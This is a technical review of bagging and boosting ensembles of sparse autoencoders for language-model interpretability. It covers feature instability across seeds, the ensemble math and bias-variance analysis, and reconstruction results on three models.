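# Bagging and boosting sparse autoencoders to obtain stable features

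## Sparse autoencoders and why their features change between training runs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a larger network's internal activity into features that people can often name. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, use SAEs mostly on language models. Two SAEs trained on the same data learn partly different features even if only the random seed that sets their starting weights differs. Several groups have tried to use this variation by training multiple SAEs and combining them. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) applied bagging and boosting, two standard methods from supervised learning. Others have pooled the features that recur across runs. It is still unclear how far these methods produce features that researchers can count on finding again.

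### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At every layer, a language model turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Single entries of that vector tend to respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting them one by one rarely works. SAEs are based on the assumption that the meaningful units are directions in activation space, that there are many more of these directions than entries in the vector, and that only a few are in use on any given token.

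Let $\mathbf{a}$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries. An SAE with $m$ latents, where $m$ is larger than $d$, rebuilds it as

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,h(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The encoder $\mathbf{W}_{enc}$ gives the vector a score for each latent, the activation function $h$ sets most of those scores to zero, and the surviving coefficients $c_i$ fix how much of each decoder direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ goes into the sum. A latent is one such unit, with its encoder and decoder vectors (many papers call it a feature). The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise this loss over $N$ tokens:

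$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\;\lVert \mathbf{a}^{(n)} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(n)}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{c}^{(n)}\rVert_p\;\right]$$

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction, the other term penalises heavy use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

SAEs differ mainly in the choice of $h$. ReLU keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero. It needs the penalty, usually the sum of the coefficients (the L1 norm), which reduces the size of the coefficients as well as their number and so hurts reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought TopK to large language models. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so $\lambda$ can be zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each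 latent its own learned threshold, zeroes any score below it and leaves larger scores unchanged. The penalty is then on the number of active latents.

That count, averaged over tokens, is L0. Researchers set it in advance with TopK, but have to tune for it with ReLU and JumpReLU. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. For each of the $d$ dimensions, it is one minus the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared deviation from the mean, and these values are then averaged over dimensions. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

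An SAE can score well on both scales even if its latents mean nothing. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct its input perfectly and have no structure worth studying. Interpretability therefore has to be measured separately, and the measurement has to be automatic because dictionaries contain tens of thousands of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline in which one language model reads 40 short passages on which a latent fires and describes the pattern. Another model is then tested using only that description. In detection scoring, it has to pick out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it has to judge whether the highlighted tokens within a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In the older simulation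 method, a model predicts the activation strength at every token, and the predictions are correlated with the true values.

These scores are noisier than they look. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the sample of passages, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the SAE architecture did. Detection scores were the most robust, but when the researchers drew new passages from the same corpus, the reliability of individual latents' detection scores was only 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on the other, on a scale where anything under 0.5 counts as poor. Average scores barely changed between corpora, so an average over many latents is more trustworthy than a ranking of individual latents.

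### Matching latents from two runs

Reordering an SAE's latents the same way in the encoder and decoder doesn't change the function it computes, so latent 500 in one run has no special relation to latent 500 in another. Researchers instead compare the latents' directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Researchers often count two latents as a match if their similarity is 0.7 or more. This threshold has some empirical support. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. Latents whose best match in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while those above it tended to make it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. On Gemma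 2 2B, a larger model, the threshold was closer to 0.4, so 0.7 is only a rule of thumb for particular SAEs.

Matching latents between runs also requires choosing whether several latents may share the same match. Nearest-neighbour matching allows this, pairing each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The choice seems to matter little in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and got sets of matched latents that overlapped by 98%.

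The choice of which measure to report after matching matters a good deal more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three: the mean of the best similarities, the fraction of latents above 0.7, and a stricter count of "shared" latents whose encoder and decoder vectors must both agree. The same pair of SAEs can score well on the mean but poorly on the strict count.

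Latents with similar directions also appear to behave similarly. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether matched latents fire on the same tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

### How much a change of seed matters

A result in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) prompted most of this work. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training corpus, in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the two SAEs' latents, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder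 vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By that test, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. The similarity scores formed two clusters, one for latents with close matches and one for latents with no real counterpart, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans.

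The orphan group shrinks slowly as more runs are added. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with seven more seeds and matched all 36 pairs of the resulting nine SAEs. About 35% of the latents in a run, or roughly 11,500 (calculated from their figures), still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero, which hints that even a tenth or twentieth run would contain latents found in no other run.

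Many orphans score badly on detection, and latents that recur in more runs score higher on average, but a fair number of orphans have good explanations. One run contained a latent for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, with a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked such pairs for the contrast, so the pairs show that a single run can miss an interpretable latent, but not how often this happens. A high detection score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could reach high scores too.

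In the Pythia experiments, overlap between runs fell as the dictionary or $k$ grew and rose with longer training. Lim and colleagues saw the same effect of $k$ in SAEs with 8,192 latents trained on Pythia-70m. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents recurred in both of the other two runs at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$, and only 3.4% at $k=256$. Most latents at $k=256$ hardly fired at all, which explains part of the drop, but even among the live ones only about 16% recurred. Gerasimov and colleagues tracked SAEs on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the share of latents that reappeared in almost no other run dropped early, then levelled off at around 8%.

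Earlier work had found features to be much more stable between training runs. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds, and Leask and colleagues reported that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 between GPT-2 ReLU SAEs of equal size. Paulo and Belrose attributed the difference to the earlier SAEs' smaller dictionaries and different activation function. Dictionary size seems the weaker explanation, because the SAEs of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, and the one they analysed most closely kept about 26,000 alive, which is not much smaller than 32,768.

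There is better evidence that the activation function matters. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs on GPT-2 when they trained with the L1 penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with the same dictionary size and nearly equal L0, and found that 0.3% of ReLU latents almost never reappeared, compared with 9.8% of TopK latents. The ReLU SAE had worse reconstruction, with an explained variance of 0.833 compared with 0.892 for TopK.

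In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) rank the architectures in the opposite order from Paulo and Belrose. They found TopK among the most consistent of seven SAE types on Pythia-160M, with a mean matched similarity of 0.80. However, they had tuned every type for consistency, and their standard ReLU SAEs contained many rarely firing latents that lowered the average. Even with TopK's mean of 0.80, about one matched pair in six had a similarity below 0.58 (a calculation from their counts). The conflict with Paulo and Belrose is therefore probably milder than the opposite rankings suggest, although nobody has run the two protocols on the same SAEs.

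To explain why runs diverge, Paulo and Belrose point to the loss function, which is non-convex and so has many local optima where training can settle. Song and colleagues experimented on artificial data, where the true features are known. When they gave an SAE 160 latents to represent 80 true features, it recovered those features well (a similarity of 0.95), but separate runs agreed with each other less (0.77) because the spare latents left several equally good choices. With 80 latents for 800 true features, agreement between runs dropped to 0.60.

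Gerasimov and colleagues add a geometric cause. When several features lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, many different sets of directions describe that subspace about equally well, and each run learns its own set. In their toy dataset, 20 of 100 features shared a single plane. Latents for those 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the rest almost always did. An orphan latent may therefore be a different direction in the same subspace, rather than a source of information that the other run lacks. This complicates attempts to gain knowledge by collecting orphans.

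### Bagging, boosting and what they might offer

For decades, supervised learning has combined models that disagree. Leo Breiman's bagging (bootstrap aggregating, 1996) fits a model to each of many random resamples of the training data and averages their predictions, so that errors from random sampling partly cancel. This mainly reduces variance, the part of the error that changes from one fit to the next. Boosting, in the form Jerome Friedman described in 2001, fits simple models in sequence, each to the errors that remain, and adds up their outputs. This mainly reduces bias, the part of the error that a single weak model makes every time. Gadgil and colleagues apply both ideas to SAEs. Their bagging varies the starting weights instead of resampling the data, and their boosting fits each new SAE to the residual that earlier ones left unreconstructed.

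The analogy is imperfect because a forecaster who averages a hundred models cares mainly about the combined prediction, whereas interpretability researchers want the individual features. A better combined reconstruction is therefore only a first step, and an ensemble of SAEs could improve on a single SAE in three ways. The first is coverage, since nine runs together contain interpretable latents that no single run has. The second is reproducibility, which would require another team using new seeds to get much the same dictionary. This is less certain, because an ensemble that includes every latent also includes the orphans. The third is better performance on practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in text or removing a spurious cue from a classifier. A larger dictionary could improve coverage and still do poorly on these tasks if most of the latents it adds describe the same few subspaces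 again.

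## How the ensembles are built and what can be proved about them

Gadgil and colleagues combine SAEs into an ensemble by adding their reconstructions of an activation, each multiplied by a fixed weight. This weighted sum also determines what the ensemble's dictionary contains.

### Adding reconstructions joins the dictionaries

Take $J$ SAEs with the same architecture and $m$ latents each, and write $g(\cdot\,;\theta^{(j)})$ for the function that SAE number $j$ computes with its weights $\theta^{(j)}$. An ensemble has the form

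$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha^{(j)}\,g(\cdot\,;\theta^{(j)}),\qquad \alpha^{(j)}\ge 0$$

The dot stands for the input, which can differ from one member to the next. Each member outputs its decoder directions, weighted by its coefficients, plus a bias, so the ensemble's reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf a}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha^{(j)}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i^{(j)}\,\mathbf f_i^{(j)}+\mathbf b_{dec}^{(j)}\Big)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\alpha^{(j)}c_i^{(j)}\big)\,\mathbf f_i^{(j)}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha^{(j)}\mathbf b_{dec}^{(j)}$$

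The proof consists only of multiplying out the brackets in the second step. In matrix form, this means placing the decoders side by side and stacking the rescaled coefficients into one long vector. The result has the form of a reconstruction from a single SAE with $mJ$ latents, whose dictionary contains every direction from every member. Gadgil and colleagues multiply the weights into the coefficients so that the decoder directions keep their unit length.

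This step does not merge duplicates. If all eight members of an averaged ensemble learn the same latent, the joined dictionary contains it eight times, each copy with an eighth of its usual coefficient. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their pooling of latents follows "the same bagging intuition", but they remove near-duplicates first.

Active latents also add up across members, so the ensemble is much less sparse than any one of them. For Pythia-160M, Gadgil and colleagues use TopK SAEs with $k=128$, so an ensemble of eight can have 1,024 latents active on one token (a calculation from their settings). The activation vector has only 768 entries.

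The equivalence holds only for decoding. If the members are ReLU SAEs that all receive the same activation, their encoders can also be stacked, and the ensemble is one wide ReLU SAE. This fails for TopK SAEs because each member keeps its own $k$ largest scores, whereas a single wide TopK SAE would keep the largest scores overall. In a boosted ensemble, the later encoders receive the error left by the earlier SAEs, so the coefficients come from a deeper network than an SAE's single encoding layer.

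### Naive bagging

For naive bagging, Gadgil and colleagues draw $J$ sets of random initial weights, train each SAE on the same data with the ordinary loss, and average the outputs:

$$g_{NB}(\mathbf a)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g(\mathbf a;\theta^{(j)})$$

The runs don't depend on one another, so they can go in parallel. The bagging is called "naive" because every member trains on the full dataset instead of a bootstrap sample.

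In a two-dimensional example, two SAEs reconstruct the activation $(2,1)$. SAE A has one active latent, with direction $(1,0)$ and coefficient 2, so it outputs $(2,0)$, with a squared error of 1. SAE B also has one active latent, with direction $(0.8,0.6)$ and coefficient 2.2, so it outputs $(1.76,1.32)$, with a squared error of 0.16. The average output is $(1.88,0.66)$, with a squared error of 0.13. In the joined dictionary, this average is 1 times A's direction plus 1.1 times B's.

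The average has a slightly lower error than the better member here because A's estimate for the second entry is too low and B's is too high. Averaging can also do worse than the better member. If B had been perfect, averaging it with A would have raised the error from 0 to 0.25. Averaging guarantees only that the error is no higher than the mean of the members' errors, which is 0.58 in the example.

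The two directions could also do far better than 0.13, since coefficients of about 0.67 and 1.67 would reconstruct $(2,1)$ exactly. The bagged ensemble can't produce these coefficients because each encoder computes its own independently of the other SAE.

### Boosting

SAEs with different initial weights still overlap, so a bagged ensemble spends part of its dictionary on repeats. Gadgil and colleagues propose boosting as a remedy. Write $\mathbf r^{(j)}$ for the input to SAE number $j$. The first SAE receives the activation, and each later one receives the residual of all its predecessors:

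$$\mathbf r^{(1)}=\mathbf a,\qquad \mathbf r^{(j)}=\mathbf a-\sum_{\ell=1}^{j-1}g(\mathbf r^{(\ell)};\theta^{(\ell)})$$

SAE number $j$ then minimises the usual loss with the residual in place of the activation:

$$\mathcal L_{Boost}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\lVert \mathbf r^{(n,j)}-g(\mathbf r^{(n,j)};\theta^{(j)})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf c^{(n,j)}\rVert_p\right]$$

Training goes as follows:

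1. Train the first SAE on the activations in the ordinary way, then freeze it.
2. Give the next SAE fresh random weights.
3. For each training activation, run the frozen SAEs in order. Each one reconstructs what is left, and its output comes off the remainder before the next one starts.
4. Pass the final remainder to the new SAE, which has to reproduce it.
5. Compute the loss and update the new SAE's weights only.
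6. After the last activation, freeze this SAE too and return to step 2.

A new activation goes through the same chain, and the ensemble's reconstruction is the unweighted sum of the members' outputs. The members cannot run in parallel during training or use.

In the example, SAE A leaves the residual $(0,1)$. Suppose that a second SAE, trained on residuals, has a latent with direction $(0,1)$ and gives it a coefficient of 0.9. The sum of the two outputs is then $(2,0.9)$, and the error drops from 1 to 0.01. The example favors boosting, since the new direction happens to fit this residual exactly, but it shows that the second SAE corrects the first instead of being averaged with it, as it would be in bagging.

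Unlike Friedman's boosting, where each new model receives the original inputs and only its target changes, the SAE version uses the residual as both input and target. The second SAE therefore cannot use anything the first reconstructed perfectly, even if it would help to explain the rest.

Gadgil and colleagues keep $\lambda$ and $p$ the same at every stage, which affects later SAEs more than earlier ones. In a ReLU SAE with the L1 penalty, a latent with activation $c$, taken alone, contributes $(s-c)^2+\lambda c$ to the loss, where $s$ is the length of the residual's component along the latent's direction. This is smallest at $c=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. As the residuals shrink, more of these components fall below $\lambda/2$, so activating a latent in a later SAE lowers the loss less often. TopK has the opposite problem, because it keeps up to $k$ latents active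 even when the residual is small.

### What averaging does to the error

Gadgil and colleagues justify both methods by splitting the expected reconstruction error into bias and variance. Fix the training data and one activation $\mathbf a$, so that the seeds are the only source of chance. Let $\hat{\mathbf a}$ be the ensemble's reconstruction and $\boldsymbol\mu$ its mean over all possible seeds. Writing the error as $(\mathbf a-\boldsymbol\mu)+(\boldsymbol\mu-\hat{\mathbf a})$ and expanding the square gives

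$$\mathbb E\lVert\mathbf a-\hat{\mathbf a}\rVert_2^2=\underbrace{\lVert\mathbf a-\boldsymbol\mu\rVert_2^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\lVert\hat{\mathbf a}-\boldsymbol\mu\rVert_2^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

The cross term, $2(\mathbf a-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top\mathbb E[\boldsymbol\mu-\hat{\mathbf a}]$, vanishes because $\hat{\mathbf a}$ equals $\boldsymbol\mu$ on average.

Let $V$ be the variance of a single run. Averaging $J$ runs leaves $\boldsymbol\mu$ where it was, and so leaves the bias alone. The variance becomes

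$$\mathbb E\left\lVert\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(g(\mathbf a;\theta^{(j)})-\boldsymbol\mu\right)\right\rVert_2^2=\frac{1}{J^2}\cdot J\,V=\frac{V}{J}$$

The square expands into $J^2$ inner products. Those between two different runs average to zero because the runs are independent, and each of the remaining $J$ contributes $V$. Gadgil and colleagues state only that the variance goes to zero as $J$ grows, but their proof shows that it falls as $1/J$, so with eight runs it is an eighth of what it is with one.

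The expected error is the bias plus $V/J$, so measurements at two ensemble sizes are enough to estimate both the bias and $V$. Based on the published errors for one SAE and for eight, variance, which is the most that averaging can remove, makes up about 18% of a single SAE's error on GELU-1L, a one-layer language model, and about 77% on Gemma 2 2B.

Averaging cancels errors only if the SAEs were trained from independent seeds, and researchers who download SAEs may not have such runs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Averaging those SAEs would not remove errors caused by the shared seed.

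The result also depends on holding the training data fixed. If every member trains on the same corpus, they all inherit its peculiarities, and this shared error sits in the bias term. Let $\boldsymbol\mu_D$ and $V_D$ be the mean and the single-run variance for a training set $D$. Over random training sets as well as seeds, the variance of the averaged ensemble is

$$\mathbb E_D\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_D-\mathbb E_D\boldsymbol\mu_D\rVert_2^2+\frac{\mathbb E_D[V_D]}{J}$$

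and only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. Breiman's bagging aims at the first term, the part due to the sample of data. Naive bagging leaves it untouched.

### The guarantee for boosting

For boosting, Gadgil and colleagues prove that the bias term stays below some constant as the number of SAEs grows. They assume that, with enough SAEs, the average bias on the training activations is at most $\varepsilon_I$, and that the bias on a new activation exceeds this average by at most $\varepsilon_G$. Adding the two bounds shows that the bias on a new activation is at most $\varepsilon_I+\varepsilon_G$.

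The proposition comes close to assuming its conclusion, because its second assumption is that boosting eventually fits the training data well, which is what a reader would want proved. The sizes of the constants are also not stated. A boosted ensemble in which every SAE after the first outputs zero satisfies the second assumption, with $\varepsilon_I$ set to the training error of the first SAE, but gains nothing from boosting. The bound also doesn't cover the variance of a boosted ensemble. Gadgil and colleagues call the proposition "not surprising" given its assumptions, but find it useful for identifying where boosting could fail, either on activations unlike the training data or with SAEs too tightly constrained to fit the residual. Other researchers have added residual SAEs to existing ones for new text domains because the activations there differ from the training data.

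Much weaker assumptions are enough to show that the training error shouldn't rise from one stage to the next. An SAE with all its coefficients and its decoder bias at zero outputs zero, so it leaves the residual unchanged and has no sparsity penalty. If training brings a new SAE's loss at least as low as that, adding it can't raise the average error on the training data. This doesn't guarantee any particular rate of improvement, but the training error fell at every stage when Gadgil and colleagues trained ensembles of eight SAEs.

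### Reconstruction does not identify features

Both propositions concern the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, and that distance does not determine the dictionary's directions. For example, the point $(2,1)$ equals both $2(1,0) + 1(0,1)$ and $2.2(0.8,0.6) + 0.4(0.6,-0.8)$. The two dictionaries have no direction in common, yet each reconstructs the point perfectly with two positive coefficients. If the language model used one of these pairs of directions, we could not tell which one from the reconstruction error.

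On the toy dataset of Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs also recovered the subspace that some of the features shared, but not the individual features. Averaging doesn't fix this, because it blends the outputs of the runs while the joined dictionary still holds each run's own directions. Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and write that theory linking reconstruction to the identification of interpretable features would be more directly useful than their results.

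Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, set out what a theorem about features would require. They compare an SAE trained on a full dataset with one trained on a random fraction of it, and prove that the two dictionaries converge, apart from the order of the latents, as the data grow. The proof needs four conditions:

- Both runs optimise the same objective.
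- The average loss on each sample approaches the true expected loss.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution for its sample.
- All the best solutions contain the same features, and any clearly different dictionary does measurably worse.

The argument depends mostly on the last condition, which is disputed. The same argument would apply to two runs on identical data with different seeds, yet two such runs by Paulo and Belrose shared fewer than half of their latents. A finite experiment can't refute a theorem about infinite data, but the low overlap suggests that either training stops well short of the best solution or there are many equally good ones, and adding ensemble members would not help in either case.

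### Matching pursuit works through one dictionary

Boosting is easy to confuse with MP-SAE, which also works on residuals. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built this SAE around matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm. MP-SAE has a single dictionary, and its encoder selects latents one at a time. At each step, the encoder takes the inner product of the current residual with every direction in the dictionary, selects the direction with the highest value, uses that value as the coefficient, and subtracts the scaled direction from the residual. It then searches the same dictionary again using the new residual.

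If the selected direction $\mathbf f$ has unit length, the new residual is $\mathbf r-(\mathbf f^\top\mathbf r)\mathbf f$, which is orthogonal to $\mathbf f$. Each step therefore removes the residual's entire component along the chosen direction. A later step can reintroduce some of that component, because the residual is only guaranteed to be orthogonal to the latest direction, although Costa and colleagues found it nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones too. The companion paper *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the residual shrinks at every step and converges to the part of the input that no linear combination of the dictionary's directions can represent.

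With the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ from the bagging example, matching pursuit first selects $(0.8,0.6)$ with a coefficient of 2.2. It then gives $(1,0)$ a coefficient of 0.24, which removes the remaining error in the first entry. The error after two steps is about 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the average. Both methods use the same directions, so the gain comes from choosing the second coefficient based on what the first step left over.

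A boosted ensemble instead selects a whole set of latents at each stage, from a separate dictionary trained with the earlier ones frozen. It needs one pass per SAE, whereas matching pursuit needs one per active latent. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) counts this against matching pursuit. It also cites a result by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso that matching pursuit improves reconstruction of language-model activations, but doesn't improve sparse probing (testing whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept) or reduce feature absorption (narrow latents taking over cases that a broader one should cover). An MP-SAE also comes from a single training run, so while it may find different features from a standard SAE, it doesn't combine features found with different seeds.

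### Resampling the data

Naive bagging trains every sparse autoencoder on the same data, without the bootstrap sampling that gave bagging its name. Gadgil and colleagues use identical data to isolate the effect of the initial weights, which is a fair choice for an experiment about initial weights. They also argue that bootstrapping millions or billions of tokens takes too much memory and storage to be practical.

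The storage argument is weak, because a bootstrap does not require stored samples. In a sample of $N$ items drawn with replacement from $N$, the number of times $K$ that a given item appears follows a binomial distribution, and for large $N$ this approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1:

$$P(K=k)=\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

In a large bootstrap sample, about 37% of items don't appear at all, 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% more often. *Online Bagging and Boosting* (Oza and Russell, 2001) uses this distribution to bag models on data that arrive in a stream. For an SAE ensemble, the trainer would draw a number $K$ from the same distribution for each token and each member, and multiply that member's loss on the token by $K$. All the members could share one stream of activations, and bagging would add little computation beyond drawing the random numbers.

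Part of the method's theory does not hold for neural networks. In a later paper of the same title, Oza proves that online bagging converges to ordinary bagging if repeating the whole training set leaves the trained model unchanged. Networks trained by gradient descent fail that condition, because repeating the dataset doubles the amount of training. In Oza's classification experiments, online bagging of small networks did much worse than ordinary bagging, largely because one pass through the data trained the networks less well than ten. On most datasets, it still beat a single network trained online. This second comparison is more relevant to SAEs, which are usually trained on each activation only once.

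A better objection to the bootstrap is that it would barely change the data. If a latent fires on $n$ tokens, Poisson weights give those tokens a total weight with mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt n$, so the relative change is about $1/\sqrt n$. Gadgil and colleagues used 800 million tokens for their main SAEs. An extremely rare latent that fires on one token in a million would fire 800 times in that data, and its total weight would change by about 3.5%. Gerasimov and colleagues measured mean firing rates on GPT-2 of 0.44% for latents that recur in nearly all runs and 0.18% for those that recur in almost none. If these rates held in Gadgil and colleagues' data, a typical latent would fire between 1.4 and 3.5 million times, and the bootstrap would change its total weight by less than 0.1%.

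This estimate has two weak points. Firings cluster within documents, so drawing one weight per document would disturb the data more. If the 800 firings came from 20 documents with 40 each, the change would be about 22%. Training could also amplify a small disturbance and settle in a different local optimum. Even so, changing the seed already produces plenty of variation, and token-level resampling has no obvious advantage as a way to add more. Unlike changing the seed, resampling would be meant to reduce the error that comes from the particular training sample, but that error is probably small for common latents.

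Training members on much smaller or disjoint parts of a corpus would be a stronger intervention. Ghosh and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained SAEs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, substituting the smaller SAEs' reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as substituting the reference's, with differences of less than one percentage point. However, with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents for a whole batch rather than for each input, only 2.2% of latents passed the strict test for a shared latent at 5 million activations, and 28.9% did at 50 million. For ReLU, the figures were 28.4% and 47.3%.

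These numbers probably understate how similar SAEs trained on different data can be, because part of the gap may come from short training rather than from the sample. If each activation is used once, in batches of 2,048, then 5 million activations allow about 2,400 updates, against 244,000 for the reference (calculated from the stated settings). However, Ghosh and colleagues also describe the number of steps as fixed, which is hard to reconcile with those settings. Different seeds are a less likely cause, since two of the three matched pairs printed as examples have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same weights.

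Training activations can also be chosen deliberately. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already selected, and on Gemma 2 2B it raised the average length of the selected vectors by 19% to 29%. SAEs trained on these samples reconstructed activations less well than SAEs trained on random samples of the same size, but had higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. Data selection can therefore change an SAE considerably, and ensemble members trained on deliberately different selections might complement one another better than members that differ only in seed.

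Ghosh and colleagues did not combine their SAEs. No study on arXiv appears to have trained SAEs on bootstrap samples or disjoint data and then merged them, though one may exist elsewhere. Gadgil and colleagues list ensembles of SAEs from different text domains as future work.

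## Measured effects on reconstruction and feature diversity

Gadgil and colleagues tested naive bagging and boosting on three language models, with eight SAEs in each ensemble. Compared with a single SAE, boosting reduced reconstruction error by 70% to 97%, and naive bagging reduced it by 16% to 67%. Boosted dictionaries also contained far fewer near-duplicate features than bagged ones. But the ensembles activate so many latents on each token that a low error is no longer good evidence of meaningful features.

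### Three models, three kinds of SAE

The models range from GELU-1L, a toy model with one layer and 3.1 million parameters, to Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Each came with its own type of SAE:

| Language model | Layer studied | Entries per activation | SAE type | Latents per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 1 of 1 | 512 | ReLU | 16,384 |
| Pythia-160M | 8 of 12 | 768 | TopK, $k=128$ | 16,128 |
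| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 2,304 | JumpReLU | 16,128 |

Gadgil and colleagues trained each SAE on residual stream activations from 800 million tokens of the Pile, excluding its copyrighted parts, and evaluated it on another 7 million tokens. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Its name is unrelated to the residuals in boosting.

Each base SAE was trained with settings that brought its explained variance close to 90%, so that the members of an ensemble would be usable on their own. For GELU-1L, these settings came from a search over learning rate, sparsity penalty and dictionary size. For the other two models, the learning rate was kept, the dictionaries were about the same size, and only the sparsity was tuned. Each experiment was run five times, and the results are reported as means with 95% confidence intervals, most of them narrow.

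No two models share an SAE type, so these experiments can't show whether a difference between Pythia and Gemma comes from the language model or the activation function.

An ensemble of eight SAEs has eight times as many latents as a base SAE, so it might perform better only because it is larger. The first version of the paper compared ensembles only with the base SAE. In the final version, the main baseline is an expanded SAE, a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble.

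### Reconstruction error

| Language model | Method | Explained variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Base SAE | 0.875 | 41.7 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.895 | 35.1 |
| | Boosting | 0.961 | 12.5 |
| Pythia-160M | Base SAE | 0.906 | 33.0 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.929 | 24.7 |
| | Boosting | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Base SAE | 0.920 | 716.7 |
| | Naive bagging | 0.974 | 234.1 |
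| | Boosting | 0.995 | 46.5 |

The mean squared error is the squared length of the error vector, averaged over tokens. It grows with the scale of a model's activations, so only comparisons within one model make sense.

The bias-variance formula gives an estimate of how far averaging could go with more SAEs. If $E_1$ is the error of one SAE and $E_8$ the error of eight averaged ones, the variance $V$ of a single run and the bias $B$ are

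$$V=\tfrac{8}{7}(E_1-E_8),\qquad B=E_1-V$$

By this calculation, the floor for bagging, $B$, is about 34 of the 41.7 for GELU-1L, 24 of the 33.0 for Pythia-160M and 165 of the 717 for Gemma 2 2B. Boosting with eight SAEs got well below all three floors, which is possible because a later SAE can correct a mistake that every independent run would make.

On Gemma 2 2B, about three quarters of a single SAE's error is variance, even though its average error hardly varies between training runs (the confidence interval is 717 ± 6). This is possible because the runs are wrong by similar amounts but in different directions. For two independent runs, the expected inner product of their error vectors equals the bias term $B$, so the bias's share of the error measures how closely the errors agree. That share is far lower on Gemma 2 2B than on the other two models, which is why averaging cancels much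 more of the error there.

Part of the high floor on GELU-1L may come from the ReLU SAE's sparsity penalty, which shrinks coefficients. Averaging eight shrunken coefficients still gives a value that is too small. JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage, so the Gemma SAEs should have less of this shared error. This explanation is a guess, because the models differ in many other ways.

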